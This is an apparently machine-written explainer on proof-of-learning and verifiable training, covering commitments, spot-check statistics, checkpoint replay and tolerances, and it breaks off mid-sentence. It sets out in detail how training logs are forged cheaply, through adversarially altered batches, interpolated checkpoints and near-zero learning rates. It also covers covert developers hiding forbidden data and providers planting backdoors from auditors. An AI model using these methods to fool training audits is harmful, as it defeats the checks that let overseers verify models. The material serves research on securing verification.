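# Proof-of-learning and verifiable training: how schemes work, how they are forged, and what they cost

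## What must a proof of training show?

Verifiable training is a family of methods for giving others evidence of how a machine-learning model was trained. The prover is the party that trained the model, or says it did. The verifier checks the evidence and wants to use far less computation than the training took. The best-known method is proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme in which the prover saves copies of the model during training and the verifier reruns the training between some of them. Later schemes add financial penalties, replace the rerun with a short cryptographic proof, or rely on evidence that the prover's own machines record.

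People want proof of training for different reasons, and a proof that settles an ownership dispute can be useless to a regulator. An owner may need to show that a rival stole its model, a customer may doubt that a cloud provider ran the job it billed for, and a regulator may want to know what data went into a system.

### The training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training usually begins from random weights and repeats one operation, the training step, many thousands of times. In each step the trainer takes a batch of examples from the dataset and computes the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers on that batch are. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the trainer moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. For the plainest training method,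 stochastic gradient descent, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step essentially as

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ)

where Wₜ stands for the weights before step t, Bₜ for the batch, L for the average loss on it, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the move.

Developers of large models mostly use optimizers with a memory. AdamW, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and scales each move by them. The step then takes in and gives back a further set of numbers, the optimizer state s:

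(Wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = U(Wₜ, sₜ, Bₜ, η)

U is the update rule. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) similarly treats a run as a chain in which each step's output is the next step's input. Recomputing a step requires every term on the right-hand side of the update equation. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one step) that leaves out the optimizer state s is not enough to resume an AdamW run, so *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, requires the provider to keep both the weights and s.

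The finished weights do not show which training steps produced them, because they are the sum of many small updates and the individual updates cannot be recovered from that sum. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that several different batches can even produce the same update. Testing the finished model does not help much either, because a provider can skip part of the training or plant a hidden behaviour and still return a model with normal benchmark scores.

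Yet the exact weights are specific to one run. Fang and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the sampling of the data. The final weight vectors had a length of about 55 and were about 71 apart on average, close to the distance of about 78 between two perpendicular vectors of that length. Someone who produces exactly the same weights has almost certainly either repeated the original run or started with a copy.

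The verifier could rerun the whole training process, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). Rounding differences between machines would also keep the rerun from producing exactly the same weights.

### Four claims inside one

The statement "We trained this model" combines four claims. The work claim is that the prover did as much computation as training takes. The computation claim is that each declared step results from applying U to the declared inputs. The data claim is that the declared data, and no other, shaped the weights. The precedence claim is that the prover had the model before anyone else who claims it.

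Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others. Jia and colleagues describe a thief who takes a finished model, trains it for a few more steps, and presents the stolen weights as a lucky random start. Every step in the thief's log is correct, so the computation claim holds, but the work and precedence claims are false. A provider who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers, may do the full amount of computing and still make the computation claim false. A timestamp on a published proof, which Jia and colleagues use to establish precedence, does not show how the weights were produced.

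The data claim is the most demanding, because it covers everything that happened in the run. Liu and Sharma distinguish showing that an example was in the training data from showing that it was absent. The prover can show that a batch was present by producing one genuine step, but to show that a set of exam questions was absent, it must account for every step, since a single undeclared one could have used them.

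Choi and colleagues also distinguish proofs by how much compute a cheater might use. A proof-of-learning has to withstand only cheaters who use less compute than honest training requires, since anyone willing to use that much might as well train the model. A proof about the training data has to withstand any cheater with a feasible amount of compute, including one who uses more to forge the proof than to train the model. They say that a protocol meeting this stricter requirement would automatically serve as a proof-of-learning too.

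### What the cheat holds, and what the cheat wants

Ownership disputes were the leading case in 2021. The cheat there is a thief who has copied a finished model, or got it from an insider, and wants to pass as its author. Jia and colleagues assume a well-equipped thief, with the architecture, the final weights, the loss function, the optimizer settings and the training dataset, which the thief may alter. The thief lacks the randomness of the original run: its starting weights, the order of its batches, its random seeds. A forged proof that passes verification and costs less than honest training is a spoof. Jia and colleagues require, in terms of expected cost, that

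cost of verifying ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of spoofing.

Unlike an honest trainer, who learns the final weights only by completing the run, a model thief has them before writing the first log entry and can choose intermediate checkpoints that lead to them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used this knowledge, along with access to the dataset, to forge proofs in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. According to Fang and colleagues, it is an open problem in learning theory whether finding a sequence of entirely valid training steps also takes less computation when the final weights are known.

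A worker in somebody else's training job cannot work backwards from the final weights, because they do not exist yet. The worker knows the task, the current weights and usually the rules of the audit, and wants the payment, or a copy of the finished model, without doing all the computing. Su and colleagues consider a paid provider who drops part of each batch, reuses old gradients or computes at lower precision than the contract states. Such a provider may also have a private reason to alter the model's behaviour, which can be worth more to it than what it saves on computing.

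Volunteers and small contributors have similar temptations. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the problem of participants who have no data and invent updates to collect the reward. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) analyses the simplest method, which is to send back the weights unchanged. A server can spot that easily, so the paper also studies free-riders who add random noise as a disguise. A subtler method, included in the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), is to send the difference between two earlier versions of the shared model. Where peers publish their updates to each other, a peer can also copy someone else's and post it before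 the round closes. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) treats this problem as central to open training networks.

These networks now train sizeable models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that peers trained over the open internet. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates at each step, and the selection system used updates from 16.9 of them. The system drops poor-quality and invalid submissions along with suspected copies. The gap therefore shows that such a network cannot accept every update without checking it, though it does not measure cheating.

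A developer who misreports a run to an auditor differs from both the thief and the worker. The developer trained the model, owns the complete true record, and may have a very large computing budget. It wants to hide something, such as a forbidden dataset or more computing than the rules allow. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers companies that answer to a regulator and states that answer to each other under a treaty. Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, models the developer as a "covert adversary", who will break the rules only while still able to appear compliant. Making the spoof expensive does little to deter a developer that isn't trying to save money.

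The auditor may also have to consider runs that the developer never declared, because even a perfect proof for one model does not show what else the same chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the developer must later match its declared workloads to that record.

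Scientific publishing is a milder version of this setting. Liu and Sharma want authors to certify what their models were trained on, so that readers don't have to repeat the training run. *SciCheck* (2026) addresses the same need and notes that much of the work on verifiable execution assumes an outside validator with a financial incentive to check, which science lacks.

### Fixing the record in advance

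If the prover could edit its log after learning which parts the verifier will examine, it would only need to do those parts honestly. Nearly every scheme therefore starts by committing the prover to one version of the log. The basic tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string.

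A hash can serve as a commitment, a short value that a party publishes now and opens later by revealing the data behind it. A commitment must be binding, so that the party cannot open it to different data, and hiding, so that the commitment itself reveals nothing about the data (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A bare hash is binding, but it hides the data poorly when others can guess it, so designers usually hash a random secret along with the data.

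A training log may hold thousands of very large checkpoints, and the verifier will want to open only a few. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The prover hashes every checkpoint, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The root commits the prover to the whole log. To open one checkpoint, the prover hands it over with the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, and the verifier recomputes that path. The path has 10 hashes for 1,024 checkpoints and 20 for about a million. Su and colleagues also put each item's position into its hash, which stops a prover from passing off checkpoint 7 as checkpoint 8.

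A training log can be protected against tampering and still be false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger in which each entry's hash includes the hash of the entry before it. An auditor checks the committed dataset, the chain of hashes, the first and last weights, and the consistency of the recorded results. These checks would expose later tampering, but they don't rerun any training steps, so a prover who invented consistent entries from the start would pass. *Position* (2026), a paper on documentation standards for AI governance, rightly notes that cryptographic attestation guarantees a record's integrity, but that its truthfulness needs outside validation.

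Completeness and soundness describe how well a scheme does that validation. Completeness means an honest prover passes, and soundness means a dishonest one fails except with a small probability that the designers can state. Neither measure means much alone, because a scheme could be perfectly sound by rejecting every proof or perfectly complete by accepting every proof. Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes under their protocol, and they bound the chance that a run with a given number of invalid updates also passes. Su and colleagues let the verifier use different hardware from the provider, so they accept that an honest provider will occasionally fail and plan for a failure rate of 0.5%.

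### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the prover has committed to a log divided into intervals, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and a fraction f of the intervals is false. The verifier picks one at random and recomputes it. The chance of landing on an honest interval is 1 − f. If the verifier makes q independent picks, the chance that all of them land on honest intervals is (1 − f)^q, so the chance of catching the prover is

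1 − (1 − f)^q.

If 10% of the intervals are false, a verifier catches the prover 99% of the time with 44 checks, since the chance that every check misses a false interval is 0.9^44, or just under 0.01. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 4,600 checks for the same confidence. As a rule of thumb, 99% detection takes about 4.6/f checks, where f is the fraction of intervals that are false.

Spot checks are attractive because the formula does not include the length of the log. If a log has 10,000 intervals, 44 checks repeat less than half a percent of the training. This advantage disappears when very few intervals are false. If 0.1% are false, the same log contains ten false intervals, and even a verifier who never picks the same interval twice must replay about 3,700 intervals, more than a third of the run. If only one interval is false, the verifier must replay 9,900.

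Shavit uses a formula of the same form to calculate how many chips an inspector should examine for traces of a forbidden run. If an owner has 100,000 chips, the inspector needs about 24,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) within 30 days. A run 400 times larger leaves traces on far more chips, so the inspector needs only about 60 inspections a year.

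The calculation rests on two conditions. First, the prover must not be able to predict or influence which intervals are picked, so it must commit before they are drawn. Second, a false interval must fail when the verifier recomputes it. If it fails only half the time, f effectively halves, and the verifier needs 90 checks instead of 44. If the prover can make false intervals that always pass, no number of checks will catch them. Fang and colleagues broke proof-of-learning by violating each condition separately.

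Even where both conditions hold, random checks support some of the four claims better than others. A worker who fakes 0.1% of the intervals saves roughly 0.1% of the cost, so missing the fraud costs the customer little. But 0.1% may be all a developer needs to train on a small forbidden dataset, or a provider needs to plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues accept that any check much cheaper than training will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points, and they focus on lies about a substantial share of the data. Spot checks can therefore support the work claim well at low cost, but they cannot on their own establish that no other data was used in training.

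## How does checkpoint replay work as a proof?

In proof-of-learning, the prover records enough of a training run for a verifier to repeat any part of it. Cryptographic proofs of computation already existed in 2021, but they would have required changes to the training algorithm. Jia and colleagues wanted developers to only add logging, without changing their models or algorithms.

### What the prover saves

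The log has four parts:

- W, the weights at every k-th step, where k is the checkpoint interval
- I, the indices of the training examples in each batch, in order
- H, a signature of the data in each batch, such as a hash
- A, auxiliary information, which includes the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and settings such as the learning rate.

The prover builds the log as it trains. It first picks a well-known method for generating random starting weights, records the choice and generates the weights. At the start of each epoch (one full pass through the dataset), it shuffles the examples into batches. At every step, it updates the weights and logs the batch's indices, hash and settings. It saves the weights only at every k-th step and leaves the weights entry blank at the others.

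When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it and a thief can't copy it. The prover then signs the encrypted file and publishes the file or its signature with a timestamp, so that a thief can't claim to have published first.

The code that Jia and colleagues released differs from this description in two ways. Each checkpoint also includes the optimizer state, because the code trains with momentum, a fading sum of past gradients. The code also computes a single hash over all the training images but not their labels, so the hash would not reveal a change to the labels.

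*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) condenses the definition of a valid log into one condition. In the notation used here, and for a log with a checkpoint at every step, it is

d(Wₜ₊₁, g(Wₜ, Bₜ)) ≤ δ for every t

where g is the training rule, d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance. A log is valid only if every step meets this condition, but the verifier tests only some of them.

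### How the verifier checks the log

The verifier first checks the prover's signature and decrypts the log. It then tests whether the starting weights look random, to catch a prover who presents stolen weights as a fresh initialization. Standard initialization methods draw each layer's weights from a known distribution, usually normal or uniform. The verifier compares each layer with its distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives a p-value, the probability that weights actually drawn from that distribution would deviate from it at least as much. If any layer's p-value falls below a chosen threshold, the verifier rejects the proof. The prover must choose its initialization method from a public list, since otherwise it could invent a distribution to fit the stolen weights.

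The test detects even a little training. Jia and colleagues applied it to two image classifiers with a rejection level of 0.01. ResNet-20 failed after seven training steps on average and the larger ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than random guessing. But if the verifier used 0.01 for each layer of a 20-layer model, about 18% of honest provers would fail on at least one layer by chance, so it needs a lower level per layer.

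Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. The prover must then also supply an earlier proof for that model and for each earlier model it was built from. An honest prover is less likely to pass with each added proof. If every proof in a chain of ten passes 99% of the time, the whole chain passes about 90% of the time.

Once the verifier accepts the starting weights, it works through the log one epoch at a time:

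1. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
2. It sorts these movements by size and selects the Q largest.
3. For each selected interval, it obtains the batches and checks them against the hashes in the log.
4. It loads the checkpoint Wₜ, runs k training steps with the logged batches and settings, and arrives at its own weights W′ₜ₊ₖ.
5. It rejects the whole proof if the distance between W′ₜ₊ₖ and the logged Wₜ₊ₖ is greater than δ.

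The verifier accepts the proof only if every selected interval passes, so an honest interval must pass almost every time. With one check per epoch over 200 epochs, an honest prover whose intervals each have a 99.9% chance of passing would still be rejected about 18% of the time.

### How much difference should the verifier allow?

An honest replay rarely reproduces the logged weights exactly, because GPUs and their software libraries introduce small numerical differences that build up over a run. Training on different GPUs can end in vastly different final weights even with the same starting weights and batch order, according to *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a 2021 blog post about the scheme by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues. The verifier therefore compares weights over short intervals and allows for some error.

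To set the tolerance, the verifier needs two measurements. The reproduction error ε(t) is the distance between the replayed and the logged weights at the end of an interval. The reference distance d_ref is the distance between the final weights of two models that share an architecture, a dataset and an initialization method, but have different random starts and batch orders. The tolerance must lie between the two:

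maxₜ ε(t) < δ < d_ref

The normalized error is the largest reproduction error divided by d_ref. It is near 0 when the replayed weights are very close to the logged weights and near 1 when they are about as far away as an unrelated model's would be, in which case the comparison is useless.

Jia and colleagues measured these quantities for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Both datasets contain 50,000 small training images, in 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. Each model trained for 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps). The results below use straight-line distance.

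| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distance, d_ref | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Normalized error, replaying one step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Normalized error, replaying the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

A full rerun with the same starting weights and batches thus ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Deterministic operations, a software setting that removes some of the randomness, nearly halved the error for ResNet-20 but did nothing for ResNet-50. They also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Shorter intervals between checkpoints worked better. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error for ResNet-20 was lower than deterministic operations had achieved over the whole run, with no effect on speed or accuracy. The learning rate made little difference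 at k = 12 unless it was as high as 1, where training becomes unstable.

In the blog post, Jia and colleagues set δ about two orders of magnitude below the distance between independent models. For ResNet-20 that is roughly 0.7, about ten times the error of a one-step replay. The margin protects honest provers from rejection, but it also lets a forger pass with larger errors. The paper suggests a different rule of thumb, setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates. With k = 1 this seems too loose, because a false entry in which the weights did not move would pass whenever the replayed update was smaller than δ. Later attacks exploited this kind of slack.

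Using one fixed tolerance also means assuming that the noise behaves the same way throughout training. Fang and colleagues, who include all seven researchers who proposed the original scheme, later called this assumption oversimplified. They proved that, under mild conditions, each step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest updates. But nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software.

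The evidence that the scheme works across different hardware is more limited than the paper's abstract suggests. Jia and colleagues describe the scheme as robust to variation in hardware and software, and they aimed for a proof to pass on a different machine from the prover's. They measured the differences between reruns but report no comparison between GPU models. A verifier with different chips would have to measure the error again before choosing δ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* later reported exact replication across three NVIDIA GPU models, using a different method.

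### Why check the largest updates?

Random checks often miss a single false interval in a long log, and a thief may need to fake only one. Suppose the thief briefly trains a new model from random weights, then appends a genuine record of fine-tuning the stolen model for one epoch. The log starts with properly random weights and ends with a model that performs as well as the stolen one. Every step is correct except the one that joins the two records.

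Jia and colleagues built this forgery for both ResNets, saving a checkpoint at every step. The jump at the join was about as large as d_ref, and far larger than any update from honest training. A verifier that replayed only the largest update in each epoch would find the join by replaying 200 training steps. A verifier that replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

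Under the top-Q rule, the verifier replays only the Q largest updates in each epoch. Honest updates tend to be small because trainers choose learning rates that avoid overshooting. A forger who wants to do less work has to reach the stolen weights in fewer or less accurate steps, and Jia and colleagues expected the resulting errors to show up in the largest updates, which is why the rule checks those. Checking the top one or two updates per epoch was enough to catch the forgeries they tried.

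The rule is also predictable. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knows Q could train with a very large learning rate for Q steps in each epoch. Those updates would be genuine and larger than the false ones, so the verifier would replay only them. They suggest increasing Q, adding some random checks, or periodically measuring the model's accuracy, which very large updates would probably lower. They did not test these remedies.

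Fang and colleagues explain that the rule would be as good as a full check only if the selected subset contained a false update whenever the log did. Selecting updates by size alone does not guarantee this. Finding a selection method that does is an open problem, and attackers later used this gap too.

### Storage and checking costs

Lengthening the checkpoint interval k reduces the prover's storage but increases the verifier's computation. If training takes T steps, the prover stores about T/k checkpoints. The verifier replays Q intervals of k steps in every epoch, so with S steps per epoch it repeats a fraction Qk/S of the training.

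The interval also affects privacy. A prover with a private dataset can publish only the hashes and hand over batches when the verifier asks for them. If every example is equally likely to fall in a selected interval, the share of the dataset that the verifier eventually sees over E epochs is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E.

The table applies these formulas to the ResNet-20 run, with Q = 1 and about 270,000 weights at four bytes each. The storage figures leave out the optimizer state.

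| Checkpoint interval, k | Storage | Training repeated | Dataset seen by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 GB | 0.3% | 40% |
| 12 | 7 GB | 3% | 99.8% |
| 100 (default in the released code) | 0.8 GB | 26% | nearly all |
| 390 (once per epoch) | 0.2 GB | 100% | all |

Jia and colleagues emphasize that a prover can save one checkpoint per epoch and still keep the reproduction error well below that of a full rerun. Many developers already save checkpoints this often, and for them the proof needs no extra storage for weights. But each epoch then contains only one interval, so a verifier who replays the largest interval in every epoch replays the whole run. Checking with less computation requires more frequent checkpoints, which take a lot of storage for larger models. Saving ResNet-50's roughly 23 million weights at every step of the same run would take about 7 terabytes.

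Storing the weights at half precision halves these figures and adds very little error. Replacing the checkpoints with hashes would save far more, but the verifier could not then measure distances, and the small differences in an honest replay would make it fail. Jia and colleagues suggest hashes that tolerate small differences as future work, though they expect it to be difficult to find one error bound that suits every choice of k, Q and run length.

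Replay also poses a problem when the training data is private, because the verifier must see the batches it replays. The table shows that even modest intervals expose nearly the whole dataset. The paper proposes secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute jointly on data they keep secret from each other, but does not estimate how much overhead this would add.

### Could a thief build the log afterwards?

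The security argument concerns a thief who holds the final weights and wants a log that leads to them. Jia and colleagues list four kinds of spoof:

- In retraining-based spoofing, the thief recreates the owner's log exactly.
- In stochastic spoofing, the thief finds a different but valid log that ends in the same weights.
- In structurally correct spoofing, the thief builds an invalid log that still passes verification.
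- In distillation-based spoofing, the thief makes a valid log for a modified model that performs as well as the original.

Their argument against recreating the original log relies on the noise in training. They add a random term zₜ to the training step to represent the effects of hardware and software libraries:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ) + zₜ

Jia and colleagues prove that the entropy of a training run grows in proportion to the number of steps, assuming that the noise at each step is independent and has the same distribution. Each step depends only on the current weights and settings, so each adds the same amount of entropy, which is the entropy of the noise. Because entropy measures the number of plausible outcomes on a logarithmic scale, the number of plausible training paths grows exponentially. The large error they measured over whole runs is consistent with this result. A thief who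 reran the training would have almost no chance of matching the owner's checkpoints, even with the owner's starting weights and batch order.

The theorem depends on the same noise that makes replay inexact. Jia and colleagues would welcome software that removed this noise, since checking would become easier. But the noise would then add no entropy, and the owner's training path would stay secret only because the thief does not know the random start and the batch order.

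A thief has no need to follow the owner's path, however, and the number of paths does not determine how hard it is to find another one that passes. For that, Jia and colleagues turn to the cost of running gradient descent backwards. Given the weights Wₜ, the thief looks for earlier weights Wₜ₋₁ from which one training step leads to Wₜ:

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0

The unknown Wₜ₋₁ appears both on its own and inside the gradient, and no known formula solves the equation for a deep network. A numerical solver has to guess a value, compute the gradient there and improve the guess. Even checking a correct guess requires computing one gradient, so a step backwards takes at least about as much computation as a training step. In tests on LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the solver needed at least about ten times as many gradient computations as training did.

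The thief could try to save work with fewer, larger backward steps. Jia and colleagues inverted 50 steps on LeNet-5 at various learning rates, repeating each experiment 35 times. At rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error rose quickly after a few steps, so the log was invalid. When they inverted 50 steps of the ResNets, the normalized errors were 0.048 and 0.016, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest one-step replay. Both inversions would fail at a tolerance of 0.01 d_ref.

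The backward path must also end at weights that look random. In another test, Jia and colleagues trained each ResNet for 50 steps and then inverted all 50. At least one layer failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by a wide margin, and one failing layer is enough for rejection. For ResNet-20, the average p-value was 0.044, but the lowest was about 10⁻²⁸. They also prove that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, which makes it even harder to return to a particular starting point.

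The general claim that inverting a training sequence always takes at least as much computation as training is a conjecture, and its proposers know of no way to prove it. The conjecture covers only inversion by numerical root-finding. The computation needed for one backward step sets a minimum for the whole forgery only if the forged log is about as long as the honest one, and the evidence against shorter logs comes from experiments on small networks.

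The thief can instead train a new model forwards and steer it towards the stolen weights by adding a term to the loss function that penalizes distance from them. But the thief would have to declare that term in the log, and it contains the stolen weights, for which the thief has no proof. The thief also can't easily hide the steering in altered training data. The penalty does not depend on the data, so its gradient with respect to the data is zero and can't be used to choose the alterations. Searching for them without gradients took far more computation than training.

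These arguments rule out particular ways of making a log, but an invalid log can still pass if it stays within the verifier's tolerance on the intervals the verifier chooses to check. To argue that such logs would be caught, Jia and colleagues relied on the forgeries they had tried. Fang and colleagues later acknowledged that the original paper had no formal security analysis. *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (2022), on the same blog as the earlier post, lists the selection rule and the public release of training data among the weaknesses forgers could exploit.

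A thief who changes the stolen model slightly, by fine-tuning it or removing some of its weights, still has to account for the log's starting point, and the altered weights fail the test for a random start. Model extraction is harder to handle, because the thief trains a new model to imitate the owner's model's answers to queries. The thief does carry out this training, so the log can be genuine. Jia and colleagues accept that proof-of-learning can neither prevent extraction nor connect the copy to the original. The owner can use the timestamp on its own proof only if the thief also claims the original model.

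## How have training logs been forged cheaply?

In 2021 Jia and colleagues concluded from their analysis and experiments that forging a proof-of-learning takes at least as much work as training the model. Five months later, Zhang and colleagues published forgeries that took less work than training. Fang and colleagues disputed some of those results but agreed that the scheme was broken, and they published their own forgeries, which took much less work.

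Most of these attacks exploit the fact that errors don't accumulate across replayed intervals. The verifier starts each interval from the weights the prover logged, rather than those it reached in an earlier replay. A thief can therefore forge a log that goes from random weights to a stolen model in many small steps, each within the tolerance δ. The thief only has to ensure that the replayed training doesn't move the weights too far from the logged ones.

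### Altering a batch to produce a chosen update

Jia and colleagues assumed that a thief could obtain and alter the training data. Zhang and colleagues altered the data using a technique from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the model's output and adjusts the pixels accordingly. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the pixels to control the gradient rather than the output.

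In Attack I, the simplest of their three attacks, the thief trains a new model honestly for a short time. It then takes one more batch, X, and looks for a small change R to the images that would make a single training step land on the stolen weights W_T. If the new model has weights W, the thief adjusts R to reduce

d(W − η ∇L(W, X + R), W_T) + d(R, 0).

The first term is the distance between the weights the step produces and the stolen weights, and the second keeps the changes to the images small. Once that distance is less than δ, the thief logs the altered batch as the last one of the run.

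Attack I would be a strong forgery if it worked, because every step would replay correctly, including the last, but the search did not get close enough. In Zhang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the forgery took 4,591 seconds, about as long as the honest run. The forged log still had a normalized error of 0.28 in straight-line distance, compared with 0.03 for honest replay. On CIFAR-100, the error was 0.66 for the forgery and 0.33 for honest replay. Zhang and colleagues call the attack a strawman, and Fang and colleagues could not make it work either.

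Fang and colleagues explain the failure by counting dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of about 270,000 numbers that can take any value. They conclude that altered images can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates. This comparison underestimates the thief in the case of ResNet-20, because the thief can alter all 128 images in a batch, or about 393,000 numbers. The argument is more convincing for ResNet-50, which has about 23 million weights.

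### Placing checkpoints closer together than the tolerance

In Attack II, the thief invents the checkpoints first and then alters the data so that training hardly changes the model:

1. The thief draws starting weights from the declared distribution and arranges them to resemble the stolen model. The largest value goes where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest goes where it has its second largest, and so on.
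2. It places checkpoints at equal distances along the straight line from these starting weights to the stolen ones, with less than δ between neighbours.
3. It alters the images in each batch until the gradient is close to zero.
4. It logs the invented checkpoints with the hashes of the altered batches.

When the verifier replays an interval, the model barely changes. The next checkpoint is less than δ away, so the interval passes. The arrangement in step 1 shortens the distance the thief has to cover. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect the rearrangement if the thief moves values only within each layer, because the test ignores their positions.

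A gradient close to zero is much easier to produce than a specific large one, because the thief only has to change the images so that the model classifies them more confidently. On CIFAR-10, these changes reduced the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from about 61 to 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that each forged step takes 31 gradient computations, one for the update and three for each of ten rounds of changes to the images. The honest run takes one gradient computation for each of its 78,000 steps. By this count, forging a log takes less computation than the honest run if the log has fewer than about 2,500 steps. The scheme allows such a short log because an honest prover could have trained for any number of steps.

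Attack III reduces the cost by altering all k batches of an interval together. The thief calculates every gradient at the interval's first checkpoint, although the verifier will run the batches one after another. This works because the model barely moves within the interval, so the gradients barely change. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shortcut adds an error of at most

η² α β (k − 1)(k − 2) / 2

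where α and β are upper bounds on the first and second derivatives of the loss. They report only average values for the two, 0.03 and 0.025. With those averages, a learning rate of 0.1 and k = 100, the formula gives about 0.04, but the true bound could be considerably larger.

In theory, Attack III divides the computation needed by k. The experiments saved much less because 100 batches did not fit in the GPU's memory at once. The table gives the forged log lengths, in training steps, at which each attack succeeded with k = 100. Shorter logs had larger errors than honest replay on at least one of four distance measures, and longer logs took more time to forge than the honest training run took.

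| | Honest run | Attack II | Attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

On ImageNet, whose images are larger and more detailed, Attack III could produce a log almost as long as the honest one, so the verifier can't stop the attack by requiring a minimum number of steps. The thief doesn't need better hardware than the owner. Zhang and colleagues forged logs on a Tesla T4, the weakest of four GPUs they tried, in less time than the honest run took on a V100, the strongest. The attacks also worked when the owner trained on one half of CIFAR-10 and the thief altered images from the other half.

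### Were the tests fair?

In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (2022), members of the original team replied that Zhang and colleagues had measured errors about ten times smaller than those in the original paper, even for honest proofs. The team had never achieved such small errors between two machines, so they suspected that Zhang and colleagues had made and checked the proofs on the same machine. A real thief would not usually have access to the verifier's machine.

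Their other objection was that Zhang and colleagues had let the attacker choose the checkpoint interval k, which they thought the verifier should set. With a longer interval, the verifier has to accept a larger δ. When they repeated Attack II on CIFAR-100 with k = 10 instead of 100, it failed. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the small constants that deep-learning software adds to some calculations to keep them stable, which stop the gradient from reaching zero even on a perfectly classified image. The resulting change in the weights is within the limit when δ is large, but it can exceed a small δ.

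The objection about k, the number of steps between checkpoints, is only partly fair. Jia and colleagues had suggested saving one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, and their released code defaulted to 100, so Zhang and colleagues attacked the scheme much as its first users would have run it. But 100 steps was clearly too long for ResNet-50. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, replaying honest training gave weights that differed from the logged ones by a third of the reference distance, d_ref. A tolerance that accepted such an error would let a forger cover d_ref in about three jumps.

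The two groups also disagree about how much compute a forgery takes. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found that differentiating the gradient, which the thief must do in every round, took more than 20 times as long as computing it. They measure compute in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on a batch. An honest training step takes about three, and by their count a step of Attack II with ten rounds takes at least 431. At that rate, a forged log takes less compute than the honest run only if it is shorter than about 540 steps, but on CIFAR-10 it needed more than 1,000 steps to pass on every distance measure. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' timings, in which forging logs of up to 4,000 steps took less time than the honest run.

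### Forging a log without computing any gradients

Fang and colleagues showed that a thief can keep the model nearly unchanged without altering any images, which avoids the computation Attack II requires. The learning rate scales every update, and the prover declares it, so the thief can declare a rate close to zero.

In the infinitesimal update attack, the thief interpolates checkpoints between a random start and the stolen weights, as in Attack II. The thief then declares a learning rate so small that each replayed step moves the weights by less than δ/k, whatever the gradient is, and fills in the rest of the log with arbitrary values. This doesn't require the original training data. Every interval passes because the verifier's replay stays close to the starting checkpoint, and the next checkpoint is also close to it.

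ResNet-20 shows how much room the thief has. Suppose the random start is 71.5 from the stolen weights, about the average distance between two independently trained models. If the log covers 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, the thief has 780 intervals, and each jump has a length of

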